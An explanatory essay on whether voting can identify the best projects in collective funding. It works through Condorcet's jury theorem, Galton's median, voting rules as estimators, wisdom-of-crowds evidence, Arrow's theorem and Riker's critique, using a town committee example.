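# Can majority voting reveal merit? Truth-tracking, private values and strategy in collective funding decisions

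## What a vote on merit is supposed to find

Many communities allocate money by vote. In participatory budgeting, residents of a city vote on how to spend part of its public funds. Foundations and learned societies leave grants to committees, and some online communities vote on which finished projects deserve a reward. Some defenders of these votes give a procedural argument, that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. Others argue that the outcomes tend to be correct by a standard outside the vote, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls an epistemic argument. Anyone who claims that a funding vote picks out the best projects is making an epistemic argument, and so needs to explain what "best" means and how voters could know it.

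As an example of the difficulty, suppose a committee of five people, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Elsa, holds $100,000 that their town has set aside for projects that save residents money. The three candidates have each completed a year of work: an advice centre for people in debt, a workshop that repairs household appliances, and a scheme that insulates old houses. The committee must first judge whether the advice centre or the workshop did more good in the past year. It must then divide the money among all three projects to fund another year's work.

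### Three things a community can value

Suppose the town tells the committee to back what the community values. This could mean at least three things. The first is merit, or how much good a project did or will do, judged by a standard that does not depend on the vote. The second is the majority wish, the option that more than half of the voters would prefer if they knew the facts. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "informed majority decision". The third is total benefit, the sum of what all voters gain or lose from an outcome, which takes into account how strongly each is affected.

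Suppose the town judges a project's merit by how much money it saved all the town's households last year. Each committee member also has a personal stake, because their own household would save something if a given project continued. The table gives the facts, which no committee member can see when voting. The members' columns show how much each member's household would save next year, in hundreds of dollars, if only that project continued.

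| Project | Saved by all households last year | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Elsa | Members' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice centre | $90,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Repair workshop | $50,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Insulation scheme | $60,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 17 |

The advice centre ranks first on merit. If the members saw the table and each judged by the benefit to their own household, Ana, Ben and Carla would prefer the workshop to either alternative, so it is the majority wish. The insulation scheme has the greatest total benefit, at $1,700, compared with $900 for the workshop and $800 for the advice centre.

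This result has two causes. Merit covers every household in the town, while the other two measures cover only the people who vote, and most of the advice centre's clients are not on the committee. The majority wish also differs from total benefit because every vote counts equally, regardless of how much the voter would gain or lose. Ana would lose $200 if the insulation scheme replaced the workshop and Elsa would gain $800, yet each has one vote. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that majority rule "fails to account for the intensity of voters' preferences".

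The three readings can also agree. If all five members knew the facts and cared only about savings across the town, they would all choose the advice centre, and no other choice would give any of them more of what they care about. How far merit, majority wish and total benefit diverge therefore depends on who votes and what they care about, and has to be checked case by case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same ambiguity in presidential elections, where the question might be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. It argues that political votes often suffer less from a lack of correct answers than from an unclear question. The issue is a practical one. A blockchain community's funding programme had distributed over $100 million when *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues,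 2025) described it as "majority-based" and "ground-truth revealing". The paper defines the ground truth as the correct division under full knowledge of each project's impact, then tests voting rules by their fit to "the true distribution of voter preferences".

### What members know and what they want

A ground truth is the fact that makes an outcome correct, fixed before the vote and independently of it. For the committee's first question, the ground truth is that households saved $90,000 through the advice centre and $50,000 through the workshop. The correct answer is the same whether or not anyone ever establishes these figures. The ground truth may rest partly on a convention. If the town had never said what it meant by "good", there might be no fact for the members to get right. A standard that the town had agreed on beforehand would be enough, because the epistemic argument requires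 only that the standard not come from the vote itself.

Each member has only a signal, a private and imperfect piece of evidence about the ground truth. Ana knows two people whom the advice centre got out of debt, and Dev sees a queue outside the workshop when he walks past on Saturdays. Voters in real programmes are in much the same position. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents aged 12 and over allocate one million dollars a year between about 20 proposals. Each proposal comes with a short description but no detailed plan, so voters form their impressions from campaigns, expert reviews, social media and people they know. Their ballots therefore reflect both what they want and which projects they believe will work.

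Competence is the probability that a voter's judgment is correct. For a choice between two options, *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) defines a voter's competence as p = Pr(s = x), where x is the correct option and s is the option the voter's signal favours. A member with p = 0.6 would be right in about six out of ten such comparisons. A member with p = 0.5 does no better than a coin toss, and one with p below 0.5, perhaps because they trust glossy annual reports, is wrong more often than right. The definition allows p to differ among the five members.

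Votes depend on what voters value as well as on their evidence. A common value is a benefit that all voters would rank alike if they knew the facts, and a private value is one that differs between voters even when they all know the facts. Savings across the whole town are a common value for members who care about the town, while savings in one's own household are a private value. The same three-to-two vote for the workshop could arise because three members had misleading signals or because three members own a lot of old appliances. An audit that revealed the facts would end a disagreement about a common value, but members whose interests differ would still disagree.

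Members must also decide how to vote, given what they know and want. Informative voting means voting as one's signal indicates. Ana's signal favours the advice centre, so she votes informatively if she votes for it. Strategic voting means choosing a ballot for its expected effect on the outcome, regardless of one's signal or true preference. If Ana votes for the workshop because her household would save another $100, she votes strategically, and the committee loses her evidence about the advice centre.

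Majority rule does not prevent this. With two options and voters whose preferences do not depend on unknown facts, majority voting is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preference (Han et al., 2023). Ana therefore has no reason to misreport which project she prefers. But the town asked her about merit, and her evidence about merit favors a different project from the one she prefers.

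Strategic voting can occur even when nobody has a private stake. Suppose that all five members want only the correct answer and begin with no leaning either way. If the advice centre did more good, each member independently has a 0.9 chance of a signal in its favour. If the workshop did, the chance is still 0.4, because the centre gets more publicity. (These probabilities come from an example about pandemic policy in the same 2023 paper.) Ben's signal favours the centre. He reasons that his ballot is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, only if the other four split two against two. If they vote informatively, such a split has a probability of about 0.05 when the centre did more good and about 0.35 when the workshop did. Given both the split and his own signal, Ben puts the chance that the workshop did more good at about 76 percent. Because he wants the correct answer, he votes for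 the workshop, against his signal.

### From a majority to a median

In the committee's second task, members fill in budget ballots instead of voting on a pair of options. On a budget ballot, each voter proposes how to split the whole budget between projects. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Elsa | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice centre | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 26 |
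| Repair workshop | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 34 |
| Insulation scheme | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 30 | 40 |

If the members consider only the insulation scheme, they can still settle its grant by majority, voting on one amount against another. Carla, Dev and Elsa would vote to raise a grant of $20,000, while Ana, Ben and Carla would vote to lower one of $50,000. At $30,000, only Dev and Elsa want more and only Ana and Ben want less. The outcome is therefore the median, the middle of the five proposals in order of size, because no majority wants to raise or lower it. A series of yes-or-no votes on whether the grant should exceed $10,000, then $20,000, then $30,000 would give the same result. The majority would vote yes until the series reached the median, and no from there on.

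The statistician Francis Galton considered this problem with committees like this one in mind. According to the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, in February 1907 he discussed two cases in which each voter has equal authority: a jury fixing damages, and a council or committee fixing a sum of money for some purpose. Galton rejected the average because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in the biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations*). In a letter to *Nature* the next month, Galton (1907) wrote that the result of a vote must be the median, since a majority would reject every other estimate. He added that removing one estimate shifts the median by only half a place but can move the mean of a small group a long way. If Elsa stayed at home, the median grant for insulation would fall from $30,000 to $25,000, halfway between the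 two middle proposals, and the mean would fall from $40,000 to $27,500.

Galton had worked out in 1899 how an assembly could find the median sum its members wanted without asking anyone for a figure. The chair names two sums and counts by show of hands how many members want less than the lower sum, something between the two, or more than the higher sum. In his example, 40 percent want less than 100 and 80 percent want less than 500. If opinions follow the normal curve, 100 lies 0.38 units below the median and 500 lies 1.25 units above it. The median is therefore 0.38/1.63 of the way from 100 to 500, at 193.

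The argument for the median assumes that each member has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, credit Duncan Black with proving in 1948 that, under this condition, the median voter's favourite beats any alternative in a majority vote. Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, explains that members of Black's committee put every motion against every other, and that at most one motion can defeat all the rest. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, state the same result for a single good that voters fund together. The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. If Carla believed that a crew with half its budget would finish no houses, she might rank $60,000 first, $0 second and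 $30,000 last.

Taking the median for each project can also produce amounts that don't add up to the budget. The medians for the three projects total $110,000, which is $10,000 more than the committee has. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) explains that taking the median for each item separately works when the items are independent, but not when they must add up to a fixed total. Black's result does not help, because it does not extend to choices that vary in more than one dimension, and a split of a fixed budget between three projects varies in two.

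Even for a single grant, a majority's refusal to change the amount does not show which of the three readings of "value" the amount satisfies. In *Vox Populi* (1907), Galton examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox at a cattle show in Plymouth. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of 0.8 percent. All the competitors were estimating the same fact, and each could win a prize for accuracy. The committee's proposals may be estimates of merit, or they may be bids for services the members want. If the town's rule is to pay in proportion to last year's savings, the correct division is $45,000 for the advice centre, $25,000 for the workshop and $30,000 for the insulation scheme. The committee's median, calculated the same way as Galton's, is exactly right for insulation, but it gives the workshop twice the correct amount and the advice centre two-thirds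 of it, because three of the five members have appliances to mend.

The median also does not reliably maximise total benefit. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* reports the economist Howard Bowen's result that majority voting leads to the efficient amount of a tax-funded public good if voters pay equal shares of the tax and their valuations of a little more spending are symmetrically distributed. Each voter wants spending to rise until the value to them of a little more falls to their share of its cost, so the median voter's valuation decides the vote. Efficiency depends on the average valuation, which equals the median when the distribution is symmetrical. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold in a community where incomes are unevenly spread.

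Writers on collective choice have taken four views of what a vote like the committee's can reveal. The first is that majorities find the truth about merit, a view that goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The second is that there is no common merit to find. The third is that majorities reveal what most people would want if they knew the facts. The fourth is that the value of an outcome depends on how much people care about it.

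## The view that majorities find the truth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, treated each vote as evidence about which option is best for society. In his account, voters try to identify that option but sometimes make mistakes. In his *Essay* of 1785, he used probability theory to work out how often a majority of such voters would be right.

The simplest version of his jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, exactly one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same competence p, which is greater than one half, and that the voters' judgments are independent, so learning that Ana is right about the advice centre would not change the probability that Ben is right. If both premises hold, the probability of a correct majority rises as an odd-numbered group gets larger, and it approaches 1 as the group grows without limit. The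 table gives this probability for three levels of competence.

| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 5 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.580 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.021 |

If each voter has a competence of 0.6, a majority of the five committee members would be right in about 68 of every 100 comparisons, and a majority of 101 members in about 98. Voters with a competence of 0.51 need a much larger group to be this reliable, but a majority of 10,001 of them would still be right 97.7 percent of the time.

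The limit follows from the law of large numbers. With n voters, the share who are right varies between decisions around an average of p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). When p is 0.6 and n is 101, the standard deviation is about 0.049, so the majority is wrong only if the share falls two standard deviations below its average. With 1,001 voters, it would have to fall more than six. As n grows, the share gets closer to p, which is above one half, so the chance of a wrong majority approaches zero.

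A separate argument shows that each time two voters join the group, the majority becomes more likely to be right. The two newcomers can change the result only if the existing group was divided by a single vote. The other existing votes then cancel out, leaving one deciding voter. The newcomers correct a mistake if the deciding voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1−p)p². They spoil a correct decision in the reverse case, which has probability p(1−p)². For p = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the newcomers are more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one.

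When p is below one half, enlarging the group makes it less likely to choose the better project. If glossy annual reports misled every member so that p fell to 0.4, a committee of 101 would choose the better project only about 2 percent of the time. Letting one member decide would raise that to 40 percent, and tossing a coin would raise it to 50 percent.

The theorem appeals to defenders of large votes partly because it doesn't require voters to know much about the options. Miller (1994), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, starts from the economist Anthony Downs's argument that people who are very unlikely to change an outcome will not spend much effort learning about it. Miller replies that the size of the electorate, which discourages voters from becoming well informed, also reduces the need for them to be. A little information often makes a voter more likely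 than not to choose correctly between two options, and by the theorem, the majority of a large electorate is then more likely to be right than a single voter.

### Rankings and cycles

Funding votes usually involve more than two projects. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to such votes in 2001, using plurality rule, under which each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a voter's chance of naming the correct option then only has to exceed their chance of naming any particular wrong option, so it can be below one half. Suppose each voter independently has a 0.4 chance of naming the advice centre, which is the correct answer, and a 0.3 chance of naming each of the other two projects. Most individual votes will be wrong, but with 1,001 voters the advice centre will come first more than 99.9 percent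 of the time.

Condorcet wanted a complete ranking of the options. He supposed that a voter compares every pair and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, again above one half. In the modern version, which statisticians call the Mallows model, a voter whose comparisons form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, discards them all and starts again. Each additional pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the probability that a voter reports that ranking by (1−p)/p, which is two-thirds when p is 0.6.

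Suppose the committee expands to nine members, who rank the three projects by how much money they think each saved the town last year.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Advice centre | Insulation scheme | Repair workshop |
| 3 | Insulation scheme | Repair workshop | Advice centre |
| 2 | Repair workshop | Advice centre | Insulation scheme |

The advice centre beats the insulation scheme by six votes to three, and the insulation scheme beats the workshop by seven to two, but the workshop beats the advice centre by five to four. If the votes expressed preferences, it would be hard to say what the group wanted. On Condorcet's view, the cycle shows that at least one majority is mistaken, because each project saved a definite sum and such sums cannot form a cycle.

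The task is then to find the ranking under which these nine ballots would have been most probable. Two centuries after Condorcet, Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet had proposed a statistically correct way to do this. Condorcet's method coincides with a rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise comparisons. Under Condorcet's model, the Kemeny rule is therefore the maximum likelihood estimator of the true ranking.

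The nine members together make 27 pairwise comparisons. Ranking the advice centre first, the insulation scheme second and the workshop third contradicts ten of them, and the next best ranking contradicts twelve. The Kemeny rule therefore chooses the first ranking, which overturns the narrow majority for the workshop over the advice centre and keeps the two larger majorities. This ranking matches the true order of last year's savings. If all six possible rankings were equally likely before the vote and p is 0.6, it is 2.25 times as probable as its nearest rival. Its probability is still only about 47 percent, so even the most likely ranking can be more likely to be wrong than right.

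A community that only needs a winner may want a different rule. Young points out that the option that beats every other in a majority vote is not always the most likely to be best, though Condorcet believed it was. Sometimes a better estimate comes from the Borda rule, which on a three-way ballot gives an option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) report in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* that Young found the Borda rule to be the best guide to the top option when p is very close to one half. In the example, the advice centre and the insulation scheme tie on ten Borda points. Their chances of being the best project are also about equal if p is 0.51, at roughly 35 percent each. If p is 0.6, the advice centre's chance is 53 percent and the insulation scheme's is still 35.

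Communities rarely use the Kemeny rule. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which familiar rules could be justified in the same way, by finding some pattern of voter error under which the rule picks the most likely answer. They required that voters err independently and with the same probabilities, because without independence every rule can be justified this way.

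Every rule that awards fixed points for each position on the ballot, including plurality and Borda, passed the test, both for choosing a winner and for ranking all the options. The proof constructs a pattern of voter error in which, if a given project is truly best, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points the ballot gives that project. Multiplying these probabilities across voters gives a result proportional to 2 raised to the project's total score, so the project with the highest score is the most likely to be best. Under plurality, each ballot that ranks the best project first is twice as probable as each ballot that doesn't. Passing the test is therefore a weak recommendation until someone shows that real voters err in roughly this way.

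To show that a rule is not a maximum likelihood estimator, Conitzer and Sandholm look for two groups of ballots that give the same result separately but a different one together. This cannot happen with a maximum likelihood estimator, because if two independent sets of evidence both favour the same answer, so does their combination. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices, fails this test. Suppose that in one district of 13 voters, four put the advice centre first, six the insulation scheme and three the workshop. The workshop is eliminated, its three ballots transfer to the advice centre, and the advice centre wins by seven to six. A second district votes the same way but with the workshop and the insulation scheme exchanged, so the advice centre wins there too. When the districts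 pool their ballots, the advice centre has eight first places and the other two projects have nine each, so the advice centre is eliminated first.

The single transferable vote can be a maximum likelihood estimator of the full ranking, though not of the winner. Four other rules cannot be maximum likelihood estimators of either. They include Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their pairwise wins minus their losses, and ranked pairs, which accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

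Failing this test may matter little in practice. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, considered it too strict and asked instead how many votes a rule needs to recover the true ranking with high probability. Under Condorcet's model, no rule needs fewer votes than Kemeny's. But Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and any other rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent order are almost as good. The number of votes they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. The proof bounds the chance that any one pairwise majority is wrong and adds up these bounds over all pairs. By this reasoning, with p = 0.6, a little over 400 ballots are enough to rank 20 projects in exactly the right order with 95 percent probability, and 40 projects would take only about 70 more.

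Plurality does far worse at this task, because the number of votes it needs grows exponentially with the number of options. It ranks projects by first-place votes, which weak projects rarely get. With 20 projects and p = 0.6, only about one voter in 6,650 would put the worst project first, so thousands of ballots might contain no evidence about whether it is worse than the project above it. This is a problem for a community that wants to rank every project, but for picking a single winner, Caragiannis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that plurality is close to optimal.

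The form of the ballot can have a similar effect. On an approval ballot, voters mark the options they approve of without ranking them. In *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, Caragiannis and Micha (2017) found that recovering the true ranking takes exponentially many voters if every voter must approve the same number of options, whatever that number is. If each voter approves a random number of options instead, the number of voters needed grows only polynomially.

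### Averaging estimates

A parallel tradition, which goes back to Galton's study of the ox-weighing competition, asks people for numbers. Galton used the median, but later writers have usually studied the mean, for which an exact identity holds. If the true value is θ, the individual estimates are x₁ to xₙ and their mean is c, then

(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, measured by their variance. This follows from writing each individual error xᵢ − θ as (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it and averaging over individuals. The cross terms disappear because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

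Suppose the five committee members estimate how much the advice centre saved households, and their estimates, in thousands of dollars, are 60, 80, 90, 110 and 130. The true figure is 90 and the mean estimate is 94, so the group's error is 4. The average squared error of the individual estimates is 600 and their variance is 584. The difference is 16, which is the square of the group's error.

Unlike the jury theorem, the identity holds without assuming independence or competence. The mean's squared error is never greater than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller if the members disagree at all. The mean may still be far from the truth, or less accurate than the best member's estimate, as it was here, where Carla's estimate of 90 was exactly right. If all five had read the same exaggerated report and raised their estimates by 30, their diversity would be unchanged, but the mean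 would be 34 too high.

Convergence to the truth requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct on average. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because overestimates and underestimates need not balance, even in a large group. The Encyclopedia also describes a result by Michael Morreau for medians of grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good". The median grade becomes more reliable as the group grows if each judge's bias, the difference between the chances of grading too high and too low, is smaller than the judge's chance of giving exactly the right grade. This condition may be hard to meet for an outstanding project, which judges can underrate but hardly overrate.

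### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check these claims where the right answer is on record. Miller used 127 multiple-choice tests that he had given to undergraduates over about twenty years. For each test, he scored an imaginary student who always chose the class's most common answer, giving half credit if the correct answer tied for most common. Averaged over all the tests, the average student scored 0.617, the imaginary student 0.866 and the best real student 0.921. The imaginary student beat the class average on every test. Its median rank was third, and it came first or tied for first on 28 percent of the tests.

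A simple model shows how this could happen. If 20 percent of a class know the answer to a question with five options and everyone else guesses, the correct option gets about 36 percent of the responses and each wrong one about 16 percent. Miller's students guessed less evenly, because some questions had an attractive wrong option that drew a large share of the responses. When he reused these questions in later years, new students chose the same wrong option. The plurality answer did well because most questions had no such option. The best student did even better, but the class might not have picked that student to follow before seeing the marks.

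Miller also looked at what American voters knew in 1984. In a national survey of 1,989 people, 1,107 correctly placed the presidential candidate Walter Mondale to the left of Ronald Reagan, and 316 placed him to the right. The rest saw no difference or gave no usable answer. A majority vote would easily have produced the correct answer, even though over 40 percent of respondents did not give it. Judging which of two projects saved more money is probably harder, because voters would not have months of campaigning to inform them.

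Mao and colleagues tested voting rules on tasks whose difficulty they could control. They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. Some workers ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, and others ranked four pictures by the number of dots in them. They collected 3,200 rankings for each task and applied each voting rule to random groups of ten voters.

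In computer simulations based on Condorcet's model, plurality had consistently been the worst of the rules at identifying the best option. With real voters it was never the worst, and Borda, which had done well in the simulations, was among the rules that made the most mistakes. For ranking all four options, plurality was clearly worse than Borda and Kemeny, as expected from the theory. The result for winners is a problem for the maximum likelihood approach, because a rule that is ideal for one pattern of error can do badly if people err differently. A model of identical voters was unlikely to fit the puzzles, because workers varied greatly in effort and a few wrote computer programs to find the answers. But the same reversal occurred with the dot pictures, where extra effort made little difference.

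In a much larger and broader experiment, *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues put 1,000 questions from 50 domains to nearly 2,000 people and collected more than 500,000 responses. Averaged over all the questions, the crowd did better than its average member, but its advantage varied substantially from question to question. Crowds were also more consistent than individuals, so their advantage was larger when the researchers scored performance over a whole set of questions in one domain. This favours using votes for many similar decisions, such as a round of grants, over relying on any one result.

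Funding committees don't know the correct ranking of proposals, and they usually can't learn how their voters err. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, suggest choosing a voting rule by its consistency. Their method randomly splits the voters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both and selects the rule whose two results differ least, on average over many splits. In experiments on simulated data with a true ranking, the method selected the maximum likelihood estimator when that was one of the candidates. Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, since both groups can make the same mistake.

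Inconsistency is more informative, because two panels that reach different verdicts on the same proposal cannot both be right. Berker and colleagues cite experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, in which two panels of specialists reviewed the same papers and disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers. Reviewing papers is also closer to judging grant applications than counting dots is.

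### How epistemic democrats use the results

Some political philosophers use results like these to argue that many people should take part in public decisions, because a larger group is more likely to be right. In an influential 1986 statement of this position, Joshua Cohen treats a ballot as expressing a belief about which decision is correct, not a personal preference. On this view, Ana should vote for the advice centre because her evidence favours it, but she should also treat the other members' votes as evidence and be ready to change her mind.

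Philosophers who share this view disagree about how much Condorcet's theorem supports it. Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, argue that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but reject the conclusion that very large groups are practically infallible. When all voters rely on the same limited evidence and that evidence is misleading, adding voters does not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the claim of infallibility has harmed the epistemic case for democracy by making it look too good to be true.

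David Estlund, who also defends democracy on partly epistemic grounds, is more sceptical of the theorem. One of his objections is that the result can depend on how a choice is divided into options. Suppose each of many voters has a 30 percent chance of identifying the best of 20 projects, and is less likely to pick any particular wrong one. A plurality vote would find the best project. If the ballot instead asks whether the advice centre is the best of the 20, each voter says yes only if the centre is their own pick. When the centre is the best, each voter has a 70 percent chance of wrongly saying no, so a large majority will almost certainly reject it. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem arises only when one option is much more specific than the other. Funding votes can easily have this form, for example when voters approve or reject a single project against every other use of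 the money.

Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann are more confident that voters will be competent. They argue that being wrong more often than right is unstable, because people who discovered this about themselves could reverse their judgments. The argument depends on voters finding out when they were wrong. Miller's students could check their marks, but few people who vote on grants learn which projects did more good.

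Hélène Landemore puts more weight on discussion among people who think differently, with majority rule to settle any remaining disputes. Discussion can raise each voter's competence by spreading evidence, but it also gives voters more shared sources, which makes their mistakes less independent.

These writers must also explain why the most competent citizens should not decide alone. Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but holds that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the better judges are, so anyone excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. This reply does not depend on majorities being more accurate than experts.

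All of these arguments require a question with a correct answer, and the wording of a ballot can leave it unclear whether voters are being asked such a question. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, which asked what the country "should" do. Voters could read this as a request for their preferences or for a judgment of fact. If a town asks its residents which projects they "support", they could also read the question in either way.

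## The view that there is no common merit to find

Duncan Black, who proved the median voter theorem, rejected Condorcet's theory as an account of elections. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), he accepted that a juror's verdict can be right or wrong, because one can at least imagine a test that would show whether the accused committed the crime. He could imagine no such test for an election, so he thought the probability that a voter is correct had no definite meaning. On this view, a ballot records what a voter wants, and counting the ballots produces a compromise between people who want different things. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls this the "relativist" approach and describes it as dominant in modern social choice theory.

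Black's objection is weak when a later event settles the question. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, point out that people who predict whether gold will rise tomorrow build up a track record that measures their competence. An audit could do the same for committee members who judge which project saved households the most money. The objection is harder to answer if the town asks which project was best without defining "best".

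### Agreeing on facts and disagreeing on weights

Suppose a panel of Ana, Ben and Carla is naming last year's best project. An audit gives them all the facts they ask for and ranks the projects in three respects.

| Respect | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to the poorest households | Advice centre | Repair workshop | Insulation scheme |
| Number of households reached | Repair workshop | Insulation scheme | Advice centre |
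| How long the savings last | Insulation scheme | Advice centre | Repair workshop |

All three accept the audit, but they rank the projects by different priorities. Ana gives the most weight to helping the poorest, Ben to reach, and Carla to how long the savings last. More evidence would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how much each good should count, and the audit contains no fact about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Russell Muirhead's 2014 criticism of Hélène Landemore as an example of the complaint that some political decisions have no "truth" for voters to find. Landemore's case for discussion is of limited help here, because the panel members have already shared everything they know.

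Their votes also form a cycle. Ana and Carla prefer the advice centre to the workshop, Ana and Ben prefer the workshop to the insulation scheme, and Ben and Carla prefer the insulation scheme to the advice centre. Nobody on this panel has made a mistake, although Condorcet would have treated the cycle as a sign of error.

If the panel votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result. If the first vote is between the advice centre and the workshop, the advice centre wins but then loses to the insulation scheme. If the first vote is between the workshop and the insulation scheme, the advice centre is the final winner, and if it is between the insulation scheme and the advice centre, the workshop is. A chair who knows the members' rankings can therefore make any of the three projects win by leaving it out of the first vote.

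### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other way of combining rankings would avoid such trouble. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options, with no information about how strongly anyone feels, and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
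- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

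Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all of them except social ordering, which it violates whenever the majorities form a cycle.

A special case shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose a rule for three voters treats all voters alike and all projects alike, which is more than Arrow required. By independence, its ranking of two projects can depend only on how the voters rank that pair. If they split two to one, the rule can follow the majority, follow the minority or declare a tie, and it must do the same for every pair that splits this way. Following the majority produces the panel's cycle, and following the minority produces the same cycle in reverse.

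Declaring a tie whenever the voters split two to one fails on a different set of ballots. Suppose Ana and Ben rank the advice centre first, the workshop second and the insulation scheme third, while Carla ranks the insulation scheme first, the advice centre second and the workshop third. The voters split two to one between the insulation scheme and each of the other projects, so it ties with both. In a ranking, the advice centre and the workshop must then tie with each other. But all three voters prefer the advice centre to the workshop, so the weak Pareto condition requires the advice centre to rank higher. Arrow's full proof also covers rules that favour some voters or some projects.

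The theorem does not apply where voters' rankings are sure to be single-peaked, because majorities then cannot cycle. Miller (1997), in *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate*, gives the example of British voters who all place the Liberals between Labour and the Conservatives, and so never rank the Liberals last. The panel's rankings don't fit this pattern. Each project is one member's last choice, so none can be the middle option.

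### Riker's argument

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used Arrow's theorem to attack the idea that elections express a popular will. He defined "populism" as the belief that what the people want, as revealed by voting, ought to be policy. He argued that voting does not reveal what the people want, because the outcome also depends on the voting rule and the agenda.

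The ballots of 19 residents show how much the rule can matter.

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Repair workshop | Advice centre | Insulation scheme |
| 4 | Advice centre | Repair workshop | Insulation scheme |
| 2 | Advice centre | Insulation scheme | Repair workshop |
| 4 | Insulation scheme | Repair workshop | Advice centre |
| 3 | Insulation scheme | Advice centre | Repair workshop |

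The insulation scheme wins under plurality rule, with seven first places against six for each of the others. The advice centre wins under the Borda rule with 21 points, ahead of the workshop with 20 and the insulation scheme with 16. In pairwise votes, the workshop beats each of the other projects by ten votes to nine. The insulation scheme, though it wins under plurality rule, would lose a pairwise vote against either rival.

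Each rule has a reasonable defence. Plurality finds the project with the most enthusiasts, Borda takes account of the whole ballot, and pairwise voting finds the project that no majority would replace. But an objection that Condorcet made in 1785 applies to the Borda result. Young reports that Condorcet thought using votes about a third candidate to judge between two others was bound to lead to error. Here, if the two residents in the third row moved the insulation scheme from second place to last, the workshop would gain two points and overtake the advice centre, although nobody had changed their mind about which of those two projects was better.

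Riker added that voters can misreport their preferences and that observers usually cannot tell when they do. In a passage quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, he concluded that even honest results are meaningless because they "cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". He gave elections the more modest role of letting citizens remove officials.

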